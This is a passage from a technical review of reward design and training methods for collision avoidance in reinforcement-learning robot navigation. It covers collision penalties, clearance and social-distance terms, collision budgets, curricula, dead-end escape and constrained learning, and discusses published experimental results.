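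This explains why a robot can profit from a run that ends in a crash. Without discounting, a robot that starts 4 m from the goal and crashes halfway keeps 6 points of progress under the reward of Amir and colleagues. If the designer instead defines the potential as three times the progress since the start and sets it to zero at the end of the run, the robot loses those 6 points when it crashes. A robot that reaches the goal also loses its 12 points, so only the original goal bonus, collision penalty and per-step penalties distinguish the two runs.

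Published rewards often ignore these conditions. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examined ten rewards for self-driving cars in detail and were confident that eight included shaping. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it preserved the best policy.

### How much risk a reward accepts

Even perfect shaping only preserves the policy that is best under the original reward, and that policy may take more risks than the designer intended. The risk it accepts is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a robot can take a risky shortcut or a safe detour that needs 100 more steps. The reward is +1 for arriving and −1 for colliding, with no progress rewards. Assume also that a crash on the shortcut would happen at about the time the robot would have arrived.

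Without discounting and with a step cost of 0.001, the detour is worth 0.1 less than a safe trip by the shortcut. If the shortcut ends in a collision with probability p, its relative value is (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, compared with 0.9 for the detour. The shortcut therefore has the higher value whenever p is below 5%.

Now remove the step cost and set γ to 0.99. The bonus at the end of the detour comes 100 steps later and is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. The shortcut wins as long as 1 − 2p is larger than that, so the best policy accepts a collision risk of up to about 32%. For a detour of n extra steps and a collision penalty of size C, the limit is

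p = (1 − γⁿ) / (1 + C)

A penalty of 10 lowers the accepted risk to about 6%, and a penalty of 100 lowers it to 0.6%. Limiting the risk to no more than one crash in a thousand would require a penalty of about 630.

The result also depends on how often the policy acts. A five-second delay takes 100 steps at 20 decisions per second but only 25 at five decisions per second, which lowers the accepted risk with a penalty of 1 from 32% to 11%. Changing the control rate while keeping the same discount factor therefore also changes how careful the best policy is.

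Knox and colleagues propose a related check that compares three runs: a successful trip, a trip that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and a car that stays parked. Almost anyone would rank the crash last. Of nine published driving rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crash higher than staying parked. For the other two, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash risk at which driving and staying parked score the same. Even under the stricter of these two, driving scores at least as well as staying parked when the car crashes 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk drivers aged 16 to 17.

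If its distances are in metres, the reward used by Amir and colleagues fails the same check. Calculated without discounting, as Knox and colleagues do, a robot that starts 4 m from the goal and crashes halfway scores about 5 points, while one that never moves scores slightly below zero. Staying still would score better than this crash only if the collision penalty exceeded 6. For staying still to score better than a trip with a 1% risk of crashing halfway, the penalty would have to be about 1,300.

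That figure is high because a robot that stays still loses all 13 points for the trip, while a robot that takes a detour loses only some time. For a delivery robot in a building, the choice between two routes is usually the more useful test, because a robot that never leaves is useless. The parking test is better at detecting reward functions that give points for progress regardless of how the trip ends.

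### Experiments with the size of the penalty

These calculations suggest using a very large penalty, but training can fail if the penalty is large from the start. *OptLayer* (2017) tried two sizes on a simulated robot arm. With a penalty of 20, the arm never learned to avoid collisions. A penalty of 1,000 reduced collisions but discouraged exploration.

Knox and colleagues explain why this can happen. Suppose an untrained robot crashes in 90% of its attempts to reach a goal worth 1 point. With a penalty of 1,000, an attempt loses about 900 points on average, while standing still loses none. The robot correctly learns that its current driving is too dangerous, so it stops moving and never gets the practice it needs to improve. They suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves, or starting from a policy that already drives well. Other methods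 keep collisions out of the reward and limit them with a separate constraint, or calculate penalties from explicit safety rules.

A small collision penalty can still help a policy that already moves well. *The One RING* (2024) trained an indoor navigation policy on simulated robots with many different body sizes. Even without a collision penalty, crashes lowered the reward because they slowed the robot and every step carried a penalty. Adding a collision penalty of 0.1 lowered the collision rate from 7.77% to 4.03% and raised the share of runs without any collision from 46.90% to 60.57%. About two runs in five still contained a collision, so the penalty did not make the robot safe.

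A larger collision penalty does not reliably make a robot keep its distance from obstacles. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to reach past two pillars that it could not sense. The pillars stood in roughly the same places in every episode, so the arm could learn their positions from experience. A collision penalty is zero whether the arm passes 1 mm or 10 cm from a pillar, so if longer paths earn less reward, the best policy passes as close as possible. Raising the penalty from 0.2 to 5 or 10 produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

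Hao then added a clearance term, a penalty that begins before contact. At a clearance c of less than 8 cm, it was proportional to

((0.08 − c) / 0.08)²

The smallest clearance grew from 9.6 mm to 47.9 mm, and the path became about 19% longer. Hao also tested the arm with pillars up to 55 mm in radius, compared with 30 mm in training. Policies trained with the clearance term still reached the goal without a collision in more than 88% of runs, while those trained without it fell below 10% at the largest radius. The advantage persisted when the arm could sense the pillars, which makes the result more relevant to a robot with lidar.

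### Clearance terms in NavRL++

The reward that Xu and colleagues wrote for NavRL++, their navigation system for drones and legged robots, depends heavily on clearance. At each step it adds up six terms:

R = v_goal + 1 + 2L_static + 2L_moving − 0.1|Δv| − 8h²

Here v_goal is the robot's speed towards the goal. L_static is the average logarithm of the distances along the robot's 144 rays, and L_moving is the average logarithm of the distances to moving obstacles. Δv is the change in velocity since the last step, and h is the vertical distance from a drone to the height of its start or its goal, whichever is nearer. The last column of the table shows what each term could encourage if its weight were too high.

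| Term | What it prevents | What it may invite |
|---|---|---|
| Speed towards the goal | Idling and wandering | Speeding, or driving into dead ends |
| Survival bonus of 1 per step | Ending the run early by crashing | Waiting, or putting off arrival |
| Distance to stationary obstacles | Skimming walls | Avoiding doorways |
| Distance to moving obstacles | Passing close to people | Retreating from people instead of passing them |
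| Smoothness | Jerky commands | Braking or swerving too late |
| Height | Flying over every obstacle | Refusing to climb when climbing is necessary |

As with the logarithmic inputs described earlier, the reward is most sensitive to changes at short distances. A robot loses as much reward when its distance from a wall shrinks from 40 cm to 20 cm as when it shrinks from 4 m to 2 m.

Averaging over all the rays weakens this effect for thin obstacles. Suppose a pole 0.3 m away blocks one column of four rays that would otherwise read 4 m. It lowers the reward by only 0.14 per step, while driving towards the goal at 2 m/s adds 2. A long wall blocks many more rays, so it lowers the reward much more. A designer who worries about poles and chair legs could base the penalty on the shortest reading instead of the average.

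The formula contains no separate collision penalty. If a collision ends the episode, the robot loses its future survival bonuses, which with γ = 0.99 could be worth up to 100. If arrival also ended the episode, the robot would lose those bonuses by reaching the goal and would do better to hover just outside it. The survival bonus therefore works only with a suitable rule for ending episodes.

The height term is needed because a drone could otherwise satisfy every other term by climbing above the obstacles. Hao's robot arm could also have reached over the pillars, and Hao added a similar penalty. As printed, the version in NavRL++ can also penalize a drone for climbing to its goal. If the start is 1 m above the ground and the goal 3 m, a drone halfway up is 1 m from both heights and loses 8 points per step.

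### Rewards for moving among people

A distance penalty treats a person walking away from the robot the same as one walking towards it. It also counts only the risk to the robot, not the inconvenience to someone who has to step aside. Jin and colleagues therefore divided safety into two terms, ego-safety and social-safety.

Their ego-safety term covers a circle that extends 0.4 m beyond the robot's radius. A collision costs 10. Inside the circle the penalty grows steadily as an obstacle gets closer, up to 0.25 per step, and outside it is zero. The social-safety term places a rectangle in front of each moving person, with length

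r/2 + 0.5 m + 0.77 s × speed

where r is the person's radius. For someone with a radius of 0.3 m who walks at 1.3 m/s, it is about 1.65 m long. The robot has a rectangle of its own, and each overlap with a pedestrian's rectangle counts as a violation. At every step the robot loses 0.1 times the number of violations divided by the number of pedestrians. The division has an awkward consequence: cutting in front of one person costs 0.1 if nobody else is present but only 0.0125 in a group of eight.

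Jin and colleagues trained an ego policy with the ego-safety term alone, then continued its training with the social-safety term added to produce a social policy. The simulated pedestrians ignored the robot, so it could not learn to rely on them to move out of its way. In further tests in the Gazebo simulator, the ego policy drove through small gaps and performed better in complicated maps without people, but it easily got trapped in circles instead of retracing its path. The social policy had the best social-safety scores in crowds. It was also more cautious around stationary obstacles, preferred open space and drove in a circle if every gap was small. Each setting had only ten runs, so these results are better read as descriptions of behaviour than as precise comparisons.

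Xie and Dames used velocity obstacles to reward the robot for steering away from people early. A velocity obstacle is the set of velocities that would lead to a collision if the other person kept moving as now. From the robot's position, a person at distance D blocks a cone of directions on either side of the line between them, with half-angle β:

sin β = (r_robot + r_person) / D

If the two radii add up to 0.6 m, β is about 17 degrees when the person is 2 m away and about 37 degrees at 1 m. The robot is on a collision course if its velocity relative to the person points into this cone.

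During training, the software samples possible headings and calculates the relative velocity for each person nearby. It discards headings that lead into any cone and picks the remaining one closest to the direction of the goal. The robot then receives a reward of 0.6(π/6 − |θ|), where θ is the angle in radians between its current heading and the chosen one. The reward is positive within 30 degrees and negative beyond that. In principle, a robot could collect the highest reward, 0.31 per step, by standing still and facing the chosen heading, but the policy chose speeds near the maximum about 90% of the time.

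To test the heading term, Xie and Dames trained one policy with it and one without, then had each drive to 100 goals at each crowd size in a simulated lobby. With five pedestrians, the policy with the term avoided collisions in 94% of runs and the other in 84%. With 55 pedestrians, the rates were 79% and 60%, and both policies had the same average speed. In a more open square with 35 pedestrians, the rates were almost equal, at 87% and 86%. They trained only one policy of each kind, so part of the difference could come from chance in training, but the policy with the term did better at every crowd size in the lobby.

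This reward term guides the network during training but guarantees nothing afterwards. The trained network is not given a chosen heading and can still steer into a velocity obstacle. Xie and Dames also found failures when someone suddenly stepped out of a crowd, which breaks the assumption that people keep moving as before.

### Symptoms of a bad reward

When a trained robot behaves badly, the designer needs to know whether the reward encourages the behaviour or training failed. Knox and colleagues suggest taking a recorded run with the fault, changing it just enough to remove the fault and calculating the return of both versions. If the faulty run scores higher, the reward probably encourages the fault. If the corrected run scores higher, the designer should look at the training or the sensors.

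A robot that **stands still** often has a large collision penalty and no penalty for waiting. *Taming an autonomous surface vehicle for path following and collision avoidance* (2019) addressed this in a simulated boat by subtracting a constant from the reward at every step. The constant was set so that a boat following its path perfectly, with no obstacles nearby, would receive zero reward at 10% of its top speed and a positive reward only if it went faster. But too large a step penalty can make an early crash attractive. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* (2026) used a time penalty of 0.05 per step and a collision penalty of 30. Without discounting, 600 steps of waiting add up to the same penalty as a crash, so if a collision ended the episode, a trapped robot with more than 600 steps left would lose less reward by crashing. A timeout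 penalty as large as the collision penalty, as in DRL-VO, also removes much of the reason to wait safely.

A robot is sometimes right to wait. For comparison, Xie and Dames tested a policy that turned towards free space and stopped whenever an obstacle appeared ahead. It had the highest success rate in two open environments, but in two tighter ones with 35 pedestrians it froze and failed to reach the goal.

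**Circling** can occur when a progress reward ignores movement away from the goal, as with the bicycle. The fix is to penalise moving away as much as moving closer is rewarded. With discounting, driving back and forth still earns a small net reward because the gain comes before the loss, but the potential-based form removes this reward. Another fix is to penalise wandering directly. *Think before Go* (2026) tested several weights for such a penalty on robots that search for the place shown in a photograph. The robot succeeded in 89.40% of runs at a weight of 0.5 but only 71.83% at 1.0, because the penalty also suppressed useful backtracking.

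Besides the reward, a lack of memory or the way the robot turns can cause circling. Jin and colleagues saw their physical robot circle as it tried to line up with the exit from an enclosure, because it adjusted its turning and forward speed gradually instead of stopping to turn on the spot. They did not train it to stop, leaving that to future work.

A robot that stays close to walls is usually taking the shortest path, which passes near corners. A clearance term in the reward corrects this, as in Hao's experiment. *Your Vision-Language-Action Model Already Has Attention Heads For Path Deviation Detection* instead compared the free space on the left and right and rewarded the robot for steering towards the wider side. Its collision penalty applied only to contact forces above 200 N, so without the centring reward a robot could have brushed along a wall without penalty. But Knox and colleagues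 cite a simulated racing car that drove poorer lines because its reward kept it in the middle of the track.

Too wide a clearance zone discourages the robot from using doorways. A robot 35 cm wide, centred in a doorway 80 cm wide, has 22.5 cm of clearance on each side. If the clearance penalty begins at 40 cm, even a perfectly centred robot incurs it for the whole passage, and a long detour may score better. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) reports that smaller values for the safety-zone terms around the robot and its handler produced aggressive and dangerous policies, while larger values produced "skittish" ones.

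**Racing through gaps** suggests that the reward for speed or progress outweighs the penalty for nearness. *GLST* subtracts a penalty for speed. Milo has a target speed instead, a comfortable walking pace of 0.9 m/s, with a reward of

exp(−(v − 0.9)² / 0.3²)

This reward is 1 at the target speed of 0.9 m/s, 0.37 at 1.2 m/s and almost 0 at a standstill, so it discourages both driving too fast and standing still. But on its own it would also reward driving in circles at the target speed.

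A policy can drive too fast on a new robot even if its reward was adequate in training. Xie and Dames trained their policy on a Turtlebot2, which was limited to 0.5 m/s. This robot was slower than many pedestrians and could nearly always drive at full speed. When they scaled the policy's commands to a Jackal, a wheeled robot that can reach 2 m/s, the Jackal frequently bumped into obstacles. They fixed this without retraining by limiting it to 0.5 m/s whenever an obstacle was within 2.2 m.

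### Searching for a reward automatically

Most designers find their weights by trial and error. All eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by hand until the policy behaved acceptably. This is slow because every change requires a new training run, and the resulting weights may suit only the algorithm and environment the designer used for testing.

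Chiang, Faust and colleagues (2018) automated the search for a reward in *Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL*. They trained many policies with different rewards and used an evolutionary method to find the reward that led to the most completed tasks. They then kept that reward and searched for a better network. The resulting policies, which steered from noisy lidar readings, were 23% more successful at following paths and 26% more successful at reaching goals than the methods they were compared with.

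More recent work uses language models to write the reward as code. *Application of LLM Guided Reinforcement Learning in Formation Control with Collision Avoidance* (2025) argues that a reward written in one attempt tends to produce robots that pursue one objective and neglect the others. Its method has the language model focus first on the most critical or difficult objectives, then adds secondary ones once training has progressed.

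*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) is designed to reduce the computing time needed to test each candidate reward. Its first stage trains no policies. The software ranks recorded runs by success, then progress, then collisions, and checks whether each candidate reward ranks them in the same order. This takes minutes of ordinary computing time per round. The software then trains small policies with the surviving candidates, and the language model revises the reward code using the results. Only the best candidates go on to full training.

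The tests used a simulated robot that receives the positions of the people around it, which is an easier task than navigating from raw lidar. In crowds with randomised behaviour, CrowdNav++, which has a hand-written reward, had a success rate of 89.4% and a collision rate of 7.9%. The new reward raised success to 93.2% and lowered collisions to 4.5%. It also beat Eureka and CARD, two earlier methods in which language models write the reward.

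But the robot came too close to people more often. The intrusion time ratio, the share of a run the robot spends in people's personal space, rose from 4.2 to 7.7. In crowds without randomised behaviour, it rose from 3.1 to 8.9. This may be partly because the first-stage ranking rules do not include personal space. A designer who wants the robot to keep its distance would need to add personal space to the rules and check it separately from the collision rate.

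## Arranging the training: resets, difficulty and the use of failures

A reward affects a policy only through the situations the robot meets during training. Two robots with the same reward collect different experience if one restarts after every crash and the other drives on, or if one trains in an open room and the other in a maze. The designer controls this experience by deciding when an episode ends, where the next one begins and how crowded the simulated rooms are.

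### What a reset after every collision teaches

Most training programs end the episode at the first collision and move the robot to a new random position. The robot then receives the penalty and also loses any reward it could still have collected. If the penalty is 10 and steering away would have led to a return of 8, the difference between crashing and steering away is 18. At first, the training algorithm attributes this whole difference to the last action before contact. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (2021) defends ending the episode at a violation by arguing that an ideal policy never breaks a safety limit, so it does not need to learn what to do afterwards.

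Timeouts should be treated differently. *Gymnasium* (2024), which describes a standard programming interface for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, after which no further reward is possible, from truncation, where the episode is cut off by a time limit. If time runs out when the robot is 1 m from the goal, the algorithm should still add the estimated value of that position to the return, as *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) did in a modified version of PPO. Otherwise the value learned for a position depends on when the episode was cut off, which the robot cannot observe.

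Resets also take the robot away from the places where it most needs practice. If it crashes in a narrow gap, the next episode has a new start and a new goal, and the robot may not return to the gap for many episodes. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), who developed the *SEA-Nav* navigation system for four-legged robots, argue that near-collision situations therefore make up a negligible share of the training data.

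### A budget for collisions

In *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, Wang and colleagues tested whether a robot learns faster if it can keep trying after a collision. They gave each episode a collision budget K. Each collision brought a penalty of 10, but the program reset the scene only at the K-th one. Until then the robot stayed where it was, with the same goal and obstacles, and had to free itself. Reaching the goal or the 200-step time limit still ended the episode.

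With K = 2, the robot gets one second chance. Suppose it hits a chair at step 40. The program stores this step in the replay memory and marks it as terminal, so its value is −10. What the program does next depends on step 41:

- If the robot hits the chair again, the program stores that step as another terminal collision and resets the scene.
- If the robot moves without a collision, the program discards step 41 and resumes storing at step 42.

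Marking the collision as terminal prevents later rewards from offsetting the penalty. Otherwise, the value of hitting the chair would be −10 plus the discounted value of driving on. If driving on had a value of 9 and γ were 0.99, the crash would have a value of only about −1.1, and the policy might learn to hit the chair to take a shortcut.

The program discards step 41 because it starts from the position where the crash left the robot. Storing the step would give that position a value based on the successful driving that followed, which would treat hitting a chair as a normal part of a trip. In the tests, any collision ends the run, so a trained robot never has to continue from such a position.

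Wang and colleagues trained policies with SAC for 50,000 steps in a simulated room, ten times for each method, and tested each policy on the same 50 trips.

| Method | Success in the training room | Success in an unseen room | Average run in the unseen room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset after every collision | 0.93 | 0.74 | 82 steps |
| Budget of 2 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 51 steps |

They do not report collisions and timeouts separately, so the extra successes could come from fewer collisions or fewer timeouts. Their plotted routes do show the baseline crashing mainly in narrow passages. The clearest benefit is faster learning. With a budget of 2, policies reached success rates of 50%, 70% and 80% in at least 36.7% fewer steps than the baseline. However, training lasted only a sixteenth of the 800,000 steps that Tai and colleagues used, so the baseline might have caught up with more training.

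Larger budgets worked less well, and with a budget of 50, success stayed below the baseline throughout training. A stuck robot keeps driving into the same obstacle and fills the replay memory with near copies of one failure. Wang and colleagues therefore tested a filter that stores a collision only if the robot's heading has changed by at least 3 degrees since the previous one. With a budget of 50, the filter discarded 94% of the collisions. It also narrowed the gap between the best and worst budgets in the unseen room from 9.4 to 4.6 percentage points, which made the choice of budget less critical.

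The comparison on physical robots describes one outcome for each policy in each of four scenes. A Turtlebot 2 was tested in an artificial narrow passage and a cluttered office, and a legged Unitree Go2 and a wheeled Scout Mini were each tested in another office. The policy trained with a budget of 2 reached every goal without a collision. The baseline got stuck in both Turtlebot scenes and hit an obstacle in the other two. If the policies were equally good and exactly one succeeded in each scene, a given policy would have a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding in all four. The results agree with the simulation, but there are too few runs to estimate a collision rate.

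*LEARN* (2025), on navigation for groups of drones, also lets training continue after a crash. Its simulator bounces the drone off the obstacle and sets it spinning in a random direction. The spin speed sets the balance between avoiding collisions and being able to fly through narrow gaps.

Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, go further and stop marking crashes as terminal. They trained a one-tenth-scale racing car that a separate controller frees after each crash. Marking the crash as terminal leaves out all the reward the car earns after recovering, an omission they call a hidden collision penalty. Far from a crash, the return was about 26. With the terminal mark, it fell almost to zero just before impact. When they included the driving after recovery, it fell by only about a third, which matches the discounting over the average recovery time of 38 steps (0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.68).

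On three simulated courses, 3%, 30% and 33% of test runs with the full method ended in a collision, compared with 70%, 87% and 73% with the standard terminal method. But the full method also subtracts a running average from the rewards to stabilise learning. Without that subtraction, the collision rates were 50%, 97% and 93%, worse than the standard method on two of the three courses. When recovery was treated as if it took a single step, every test run ended in a collision. The hidden penalty is arguably desirable for a delivery robot, for which any collision is a failure, and these results give little reason to remove it.

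### Restarting just before a crash

Chen and colleagues' simulator records the robot's last two seconds of motion so that it can restart the robot shortly before a crash. After a collision, the program either lets the robot continue or ends the episode with a penalty. If it ends the episode, the next one has an 80% chance of starting about two seconds before the crash, with the robot's original pose and speed. The probability of ending the episode rises from 10% to 50% as the robot gets better at reaching goals, so the share of collisions that lead to a replay rises from about 8% to about 40%. At 1.5 m/s, the robot travels 3 m in two seconds, which often leaves room to choose another way round the obstacle.

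Chen and colleagues tested the system with and without these restarts in 300 simulated runs per difficulty level. In the most crowded rooms, restarts raised success from 83% to 90% and lowered collisions from 8% to 5% and timeouts from 9% to 5%. The fall in collisions, from 24 runs to 15, could be due to chance, but the rise in success is less likely to be. They argue that longer training without restarts would mostly add easy driving in open areas, but they gave every version the same amount of training, so they did not test this.

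SEA-Nav's safety layer, which corrects velocity commands during both training and use, mattered more than restarts. Removing this layer raised the collision rate in the most crowded rooms to 11.7%.

The full SEA-Nav system was tested on a physical Unitree Go2, with ten runs in each of four scenes. It reached the goal in 39 of the 40 runs and collided in five. The robot's built-in map-based navigation reached the goal in 36 runs and collided in four, all in the scene where a pedestrian crossed its path. SEA-Nav's main advantage was therefore speed, at 1.2–1.6 m/s compared with 0.3–0.5 m/s. No version trained without restarts was tested on the physical robot, so these trials do not show what the restarts contributed.

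### From easy rooms to hard ones

In a crowded room, an untrained robot crashes almost immediately and rarely reaches a goal. A curriculum avoids this by starting with easier tasks. Xu and colleagues raised the obstacle density through five levels when they trained NavRL++, and report that this significantly improved the final policy.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, measured how a curriculum affects collisions. They trained a simulated robot for 1 million steps in a room with two obstacles, 2 million in a room with a U-shaped wall and 3 million in a complex room with narrow corridors. They froze the first of the policy network's three hidden layers after the first room and the second layer after the second room, so that later training could not change them. For comparison, they trained one policy in the same sequence of rooms without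 freezing any layers, and another for all 6 million steps in the complex room.

The curriculum with freezing lowered the collision rate by about 10%, but the robot took longer routes. The 10% apparently means percentage points, since Marzari and colleagues also describe the rate in unseen rooms as almost halved. When the curriculum was used without freezing, the collision rate was about 1% higher than with direct training.

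They also used formal verification to check five rules, such as not turning left when an obstacle is close on the left. The violation rate is roughly the share of the specified sensor readings for which the network breaks the rule.

| Training | Average violation rate | Change in collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Complex room only | 10.44% | Baseline |
| Curriculum without freezing | 9.42% | About 1% worse |
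| Curriculum with freezing | 6.86% | About 10% better |

The same method is best on both measures, but the order of the other two differs. The policy with frozen layers also had the highest violation rate on one of the five rules, which covers obstacles in front and on the right. A lower average therefore does not mean safer behaviour in every situation.

Freezing may help because training in a new room can overwrite what the network learned in an earlier one. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Robot Navigation Generalization through Scenario Augmentation*, found signs of this when a robot trained in one room performed worse there after being moved to another. *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* addresses a different risk, that habits from the easy stage persist in the hard one. When its drone moves to denser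 obstacles, the program keeps the layers that interpret sensor readings but resets the policy's output layer, which makes the drone explore again.

### Variety instead of order

A curriculum does not help much if all the rooms are alike. Wang, Tan and colleagues identify a lack of variety in the training rooms as the main cause of poor behaviour in new ones, so they vary the scale of a single room. With a scale factor of 2, a room 8 m wide gives the policy the same experience as one 16 m wide. The simulated robot's body is half its normal size, a wall 1 m away appears in the policy's input as 2 m away, and the robot drives at 0.2 m/s when the policy commands 0.4 m/s.

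On a physical Turtlebot 2, the policy trained this way reached all five goals in a corridor and open room, while four alternatives reached between two and four. These results are weak evidence about safety, because there was only one collision in all ten runs across the two static test areas.

Jestel and colleagues generated new maps automatically and compared four types: scattered obstacles, mazes, irregular networks of passages, and layouts assembled from tiles, such as warehouses and caverns. They trained policies on each type separately and on all four together, with three training runs in each case. They then tested every policy on 1,000 maps of each type.

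| Training maps | Average success | Average collisions | Average timeouts | Collisions in mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered obstacles | 50.7% | 49.2% | 0.1% | 96.7% |
| Mazes | 66.8% | 8.7% | 24.6% | 2.8% |
| Passage networks | 80.5% | 12.2% | 7.4% | 29.0% |
| Tile layouts | 86.1% | 6.4% | 7.4% | 18.9% |
| All four | 91.5% | 2.2% | 6.2% | 4.2% |

A policy trained among scattered obstacles succeeded in 99.5% of runs on maps of that type but drove straight into the walls of mazes. A policy trained only on mazes, the hardest maps, often overshot the goal in open spaces and circled it until time ran out. Training on all four map types gave the lowest average collision rate, although the maze policy had slightly fewer collisions in mazes.

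These results support Tai and colleagues' explanation that their two Turtlebot policies differed because of the layout of the training room. They also show that testing on familiar maps can be misleading. On a physical robot in a maze-like arena, the policy trained among scattered obstacles again drove straight towards the goal and hit a dividing wall.

### Dead ends

Training on varied maps did not solve the problem of dead ends. The policy trained on all four map types still timed out in 19.1% of mazes. *DPNet* (2026), a paper on drone navigation, defines a dead end as an obstacle that curves or folds around the approaching robot and has no gap large enough to pass through, such as a U-shaped wall or the corner of a room.

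Suppose the goal lies behind the closed end of a U-shaped wall. The robot drives towards the goal until it is close to the wall, then turns away. After it moves back a little, the space ahead is clear and the goal is still in the same direction, so it drives in again. A reactive policy has no memory of the last attempt, so it can repeat this loop until time runs out. The progress reward also discourages the long retreat needed to get around the wall.

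Directions from a route planner almost eliminate the problem. When Jestel and colleagues added the directions of the next 2.5 m of a planned path to the policy's input, success in mazes rose from 70.3% to 98.8%, but the planner needs a map. DPNet instead detects dead ends in camera images and fills them with virtual obstacles, so the drone's planner avoids them.

The Local-Minimum Escaper of Gu and colleagues needs only the current laser scan and a short record of the robot's positions. It chooses a temporary goal, called a subgoal, and passes it to an ordinary local planner or learned policy in place of the final goal. It works in four steps:

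1. The program groups laser points less than one robot diameter apart into a single obstacle, because the robot cannot fit between them.
2. It finds the obstacle that blocks the direct line to the goal and picks the end of that obstacle closer to the goal's direction.
3. It scores random points within the scan. A point scores well if the robot can reach it in a straight line, if the way from there to the goal looks clear, if it is near the chosen end of the obstacle and if the path avoids the robot's last eight positions.
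4. It keeps the old subgoal until the robot is about 0.5 m away from it or a new one scores much better.

For example, suppose a wall 1.5 m ahead of the robot extends 1 m to the left and 2 m to the right, with the goal straight ahead behind the wall. The left end is 34 degrees from the goal's direction and the right end 53 degrees, so the program favours points near the left end. The last step keeps the robot from switching between the two ends as it moves. The method can still choose badly, because it treats any area the laser cannot reach as free.

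Gu and colleagues tested it on 100 difficult maps from BARN, a robot navigation competition:

| Method | Success | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 71.3% | 7.7% | 21.0% |
| Learned policy with subgoals | 86.0% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| Dynamic window approach | 60.7% | 25.3% | 14.0% |
| Dynamic window approach with subgoals | 86.0% | 13.0% | 1.0% |

For the learned policy, the whole improvement came from fewer timeouts. Collisions rose slightly, though by less than the variation between test runs. A robot that escapes a dead end then has to drive past more obstacles, which may explain the rise. On a physical Turtlebot 2, the learned policy alone got stuck in all four test scenes, but with subgoals it reached the goal in each.

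Dead ends are harder for a car-like robot to escape, because it cannot turn on the spot and may have to shuffle back and forth. *Nonholonomic Narrow Dead-End Escape with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a policy for this manoeuvre with SAC. In simulation, the policy escaped more often than classical planners and touched obstacles less, but its overall success rate was only moderate.

### Learning from recorded failures

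A robot can also learn from recorded runs without driving during training. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the network to copy the commands in successful runs. But good drivers seldom get close to a crash, so the recordings contain little about dangerous situations. Adding failed runs can teach the network to copy the commands that led to the crashes.

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, use failed runs only to estimate values. They recorded 200,000 steps from a trained policy in a simulated room, 90% from successful runs and 10% from runs that ended in a collision. The value networks learn from both successful and failed runs, though only 1.5% of each training batch comes from failed ones. The policy copies commands only from successful runs and gives more weight to those with high estimated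 values.

The weight is exp(A), where A is how much better the command is than average in that situation. Suppose two successful runs pass a table, one with plenty of room and the other almost touching it. If the value networks have learned from crashes that the close pass is dangerous, they might assign A = 1 to the wide pass and A = −2 to the close one. The weights are then 2.7 and 0.14, so the wide pass influences the policy about 20 times as much.

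The researchers tested four methods on 50 trips in each of three simulated rooms:

| Method | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Copying successful runs | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Value learning from successful runs only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Value learning with all runs mixed | 80.8% | 14.8% |
| Failed runs for values only | 85.3% | 10.9% |

Separating the two kinds of data gave the fewest collisions, but using the failed runs lowered the collision rate by only 1.4 percentage points compared with value learning from successful runs alone, which is less than the variation between runs. The poor result from mixing is also hard to interpret. Failed runs made up about 10% of the mixed data, so the difference could come from their larger share as well as from the policy copying them.

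In a few trials on a Turtlebot 2 and a Unitree Go2, the policy that used failed runs only to learn values reached its goals without a collision, while the others crashed or got stuck. In the hardest simulated room, however, the same method crashed in 25.3% of runs, compared with 30.7% for copying alone.

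## Limiting collisions instead of pricing them

A designer who uses a collision penalty chooses how much reward the robot loses for each crash, and finds out only after training how often it crashes. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer first sets an acceptable number of collisions, and the training program searches for a penalty that keeps the robot within that limit.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

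Researchers call the usual reinforcement-learning set-up of situations, actions and rewards a Markov decision process. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, which the simulator counts separately from the reward. For a mapless robot, the cost is often 1 at a step with a collision and 0 at any other step. The aim is to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) while J_C(π) ≤ d

Here J_R is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the limit. With d = 0.05, the robot may collide once in 20 episodes on average.

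The number of collisions the limit permits depends on how the program counts them. Many versions discount collisions in the same way as rewards. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 100 counts as only 0.37, so a limit of 0.05 permits about 0.14 collisions per episode if they all happen at that step. If a robot stays pressed against a wall, the program overcounts, because it adds the same crash again at every step.

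### The Lagrangian method

Training algorithms maximise a single number, so the program has to combine the return and the limit. The usual way is to add a multiplier λ (lambda), which can't be negative. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the combined problem as

max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

If a policy exceeds the limit, the last bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers the whole expression without bound, so the policy's score is minus infinity. If the policy stays within the limit, the expression is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the return. The best policy is therefore the one with the highest return among those that stay within the limit.

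In practice the program alternates between two steps. It improves the policy slightly with λ fixed, then measures the average cost of recent episodes and updates the multiplier:

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η × (observed cost − d))

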